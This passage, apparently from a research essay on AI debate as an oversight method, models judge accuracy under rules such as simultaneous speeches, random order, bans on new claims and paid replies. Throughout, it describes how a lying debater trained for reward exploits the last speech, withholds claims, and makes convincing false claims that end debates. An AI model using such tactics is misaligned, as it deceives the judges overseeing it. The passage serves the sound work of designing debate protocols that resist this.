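A random draw leaves one last speech unanswered in each debate, while simultaneous last speeches leave two. Let *F* be the points that an unanswered false claim costs and *T* the points that an unanswered true claim adds. Accuracy is then

- 70 − (*F* − *T*)/2 with a random order, and
- 70 − (*F* − *T*) with simultaneous last speeches.

As long as *F* is larger than *T*, simultaneous speeches do twice as much damage.

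This calculation doesn't account for simultaneous speeches preventing tailoring. A liar that can't see the honest side's last speech may attack a point that the speech happens to cover, which would reduce *F*. Simultaneous speeches beat the random draw when 70 − *F* + 5 is more than 62.5, so *F* has to fall from 20 to below 12.5.

Honest debaters also aim their last speeches at what the opponent has said, so *T* may fall too. If both effects shrink in proportion, *F* has to fall below 10.

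In the booking debate, *F* would probably fall very little, because the proposer had no reason to explain line 3 unprompted. In the toy version with two lines, *F* would fall by half, to about 10.

Kenton and colleagues compared the two formats in 2024 and found no significant difference. They would probably have detected the example's 7.5-point difference. Either *F* and *T* were close to each other in those debates or, more likely with untrained debaters, both were small.

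### When true claims gain as much as false ones

Suppose misleading rebuttals defeat true claims as often as honest rebuttals defeat false ones, so *F* and *T* are both 20. Accuracy is 50% when the liar speaks last and 90% when the honest debater does. A random order, simultaneous last speeches and a random order with the ban now all give 70%, so the designer can choose between them by the resources they need or by how much luck they add to the reward. Running both orders becomes more useful, because the two verdicts still agree on half the questions and are right 90% of the time when they do.

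If true claims gain more than false ones, the ranking reverses. With *T* at 20 and *F* at 5, simultaneous last speeches give 85%, a random order 77.5%, and a random order with the ban about 72%. Adding the ban gives the worst result because the late claims it removes help the judge on balance. This could happen with a judge who recognizes most lies without help but is easily confused by clever objections to the truth.

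A designer can estimate *F* and *T* on questions with known answers. After the last speech, the opponent writes one reply that may answer claims but not add any. The judge gives a verdict without seeing the reply, and a fresh copy of the judge gives one after seeing it. The average change in accuracy is an estimate of *F* when the liar spoke last, and of *T* when the honest side did. The designer would need to repeat this as training continues, since the liar may learn to make better use of the last speech.

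### Adding a judge-chosen ending

An ending chosen by the judge helps if it makes debaters bring their claims forward. Some debates will still end just after a new claim, before the opponent can answer. If *a* is the share that end just after a false claim and *b* the share that end just after a true one, accuracy is

70 − 20*a* + 5*b*.

If both shares are 10%, accuracy is 68.5%, slightly better than with the ban. This needs three assumptions:

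- The debaters can't predict the ending.
- The maximum length is far enough away that waiting for it doesn't pay.
- A false claim is no more likely than a true one to make the judge stop.

The last assumption is the weakest, because training rewards the liar for claims that seem to settle the debate. If 40% of debates end on a false claim and 10% on a true one, accuracy falls to 62.5%, the same as with random order alone.

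A judge who controls the ending can usually question the debaters too, but questioning may not make the judge much more accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that interacting with the debaters didn't make AI judges more accurate, and that human judges were equally accurate with and without it. Those experiments didn't test whether letting the judge control the ending helps.

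### Adding a paid reply

Suppose that after the last free speech, the opponent can buy a reply for 0.12 of the value of a win.

- If the liar spoke last, a reply raises the honest side's chance of winning by 0.20. The honest side buys it, and accuracy is 70%.
- If the honest side spoke last, a reply raises the liar's chance by only 0.05. The liar declines, and accuracy is 75%.

With a random order, the average is 72.5%, the highest of any rule in the example that gives a verdict on every question. It's higher than the 70% the judge would reach if every late claim got a reply, because the penalty stops the liar from attacking true claims.

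Any penalty for replying between 0.05 and 0.20 has this effect. Below 0.05, both sides reply and accuracy is 70%. Above 0.20, neither side replies and accuracy is 62.5%. If *F* and *T* are both 20, no penalty can make only one side reply, and the rule's accuracy is at most 70%, the same as under the other rules.

The calculation assumes that each debater knows what a reply is worth. It also assumes either that a purchased reply contains no new claim or that the opponent can always buy an answer to one. If the opponent can always buy an answer, a new false claim is worth only 0.2 × 25 = 5 points to the liar, which is less than the price of a reply. Finally, the calculation assumes that refutations last, since otherwise the debaters could end up in the war of attrition described earlier.

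### What each rule removes

The table lists which of the four sources of the advantage each rule removes: the missing reply, tailoring, withholding and the judge's recency bias.

| Rule | Source removed | Cost | How it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns | Tailoring | Replies come a round late | Both sides withhold claims | Controlled comparisons by Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, with untrained debaters |
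| Random draw | None in a single debate | More luck in the reward | Someone still gains from speaking last | Theory and adoption |
| Reversed rerun | None, but reveals order effects | Twice the speeches and verdicts | Both verdicts share the same error | Controlled comparison by Kenton and colleagues |
| Mirrored order | Recency, if it grows evenly | An even number of rounds | The opening side also speaks last | None in AI debate |
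| Swapped transcript | Recency, on average | A second verdict | Makes no sense for sequential speeches | Controlled comparison |
| Ban on new claims | Withholding | A referee, and some honest points | False claims pass as replies | None in AI debate |
| Judge-chosen ending | Withholding | Debates of unpredictable length | A convincing lie ends the debate | Adoption only |
| Credit for conceding | Missing reply, if debaters can always continue | Some true answers conceded | The losing side keeps talking | Theory |
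| Paid reply | Missing reply and withholding | Payments and longer debates | A known limit restores the last turn | Theory |

The rules also differ in how much they rely on the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that software can stop a debate after a set number of rounds or block a repeated sentence, but it takes a judge to recognise a rephrased point or notice that the debaters have stopped saying anything relevant. Software can also handle turn order, hidden speeches and payments. A ban on new claims or a judge-chosen ending depends on the judgement of a person or model, and designers use debate because the judge's judgement is limited.

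### Simultaneous closing statements with a ban

In the example, simultaneous closing statements alone give 55% accuracy, and adding a ban that catches three quarters of late claims raises this to about 66% (70 − 5 + 1.25). The ban addresses the main weakness of simultaneous statements, that both sides can save claims for them. Simultaneous statements in turn prevent the last speaker from tailoring a permitted reply to a speech that the opponent can no longer defend.

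A random order with the same ban still does slightly better than the simultaneous version, at 68%, unless false claims become sufficiently less effective when debaters can't tailor them. But the simultaneous version gives both sides the same opportunities in every debate, so the reward depends less on luck.

If every round is simultaneous, the judge can also read the transcript with each pair of speeches swapped, which reveals recency bias. Carro and colleagues prepared transcripts in both orders in 2026, without the ban. If only the closing statements are simultaneous, only they can be swapped.

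Neither part of the combination deals with a false claim that answers the previous round, such as the critic's claim that line 14 mishandles midnight.

### A paid reply with a length limit

A paid reply needs a length limit in practice, but the limit can bring back the last speaker's advantage. If the debaters can buy only one extra turn, and the buyer may use it to introduce a new claim, the opponent can't answer that claim.

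- If the honest side gives the last free speech, the liar buys the extra turn, answers the true claim and adds a false one. It gains 25 points for a price of 12, and accuracy is 50%.
- If the liar gives the last free speech, the honest side buys the turn, refutes the false claim and adds a true one. Accuracy is 75%.

The average is 62.5% again, and in every debate one side has paid 12 points to become the last speaker.

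The solution is to ban new claims in the last turn that anyone can buy. If the ban catches three quarters of them, the extra turn is worth 5 + 5 = 10 points to the liar. That is less than the price, so the liar doesn't buy it. The turn is worth about 21 points to the honest side, so that side still buys it when the liar spoke last. Average accuracy rises to about 73%. The limit keeps the debate readable, the payment discourages pointless replies, and the ban guards against new claims in the turn that nobody can answer. Debaters can still make new claims in the last free speech, because an opponent with a good answer can buy a reply.

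The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the ban caught only half of new claims, the extra turn would be worth 15 points to the liar, and a 12-point penalty would no longer deter it.

### Other combinations

The ban can be combined with holding each debate twice, once in each speaking order. With the ban, the judge is right 65% of the time when the liar speaks last and about 71% when the honest debater does. If the two verdicts are independent, they agree on 56% of questions and are right on 82% of those. Without the ban, they agree on half the questions and are right on 75% of those. The ban reduces the errors in each debate, and the second debate identifies questions on which the speaking order may have mattered. The combination suits a designer who can leave questions undecided when the verdicts disagree.

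**A judge-chosen ending with a length limit.** The judge can avoid stopping too early by checking whether the losing side could still catch up. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* works out when stopping is safe. Suppose the losing side needs five more units of evidence to change the verdict, its latest argument was worth two units, and it has two speeches left. If it presents its strongest arguments first, those speeches can add at most four units, so stopping can't change the result. The method requires the arguments to be independent pieces of evidence. It also needs a rule against withholding, such as a requirement to present the full case at the start, because a debater could otherwise save its best argument for later.

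**A ban with cross-examination.** In cross-examination, a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and can show the answers to the judge. Researchers developed it to stop debaters from changing what they meant by a vague term, but it could also help enforce a ban. The proposer could ask the critic's earlier copy whether the program sorts the bookings correctly. If the copy says yes, the late claim about text order contradicts that answer, and the referee can check for a contradiction more easily than decide whether a claim is new. If the copy says no, the proposer learns of the objection in time to cite line 3. The proposer still has to think of the right question, and a critic may learn to give evasive answers.

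**A penalty for false accusations.** The researchers whose critic learned to wait suggested a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. To show this, the proposer needs a turn after the critic's last speech, and so gets the last word. A proposer with a wrong program could then dismiss a correct criticism as spurious, and the penalty would fall on the honest critic. To prevent this, the designer could let the critic buy one more reply, limited to the criticism in dispute.
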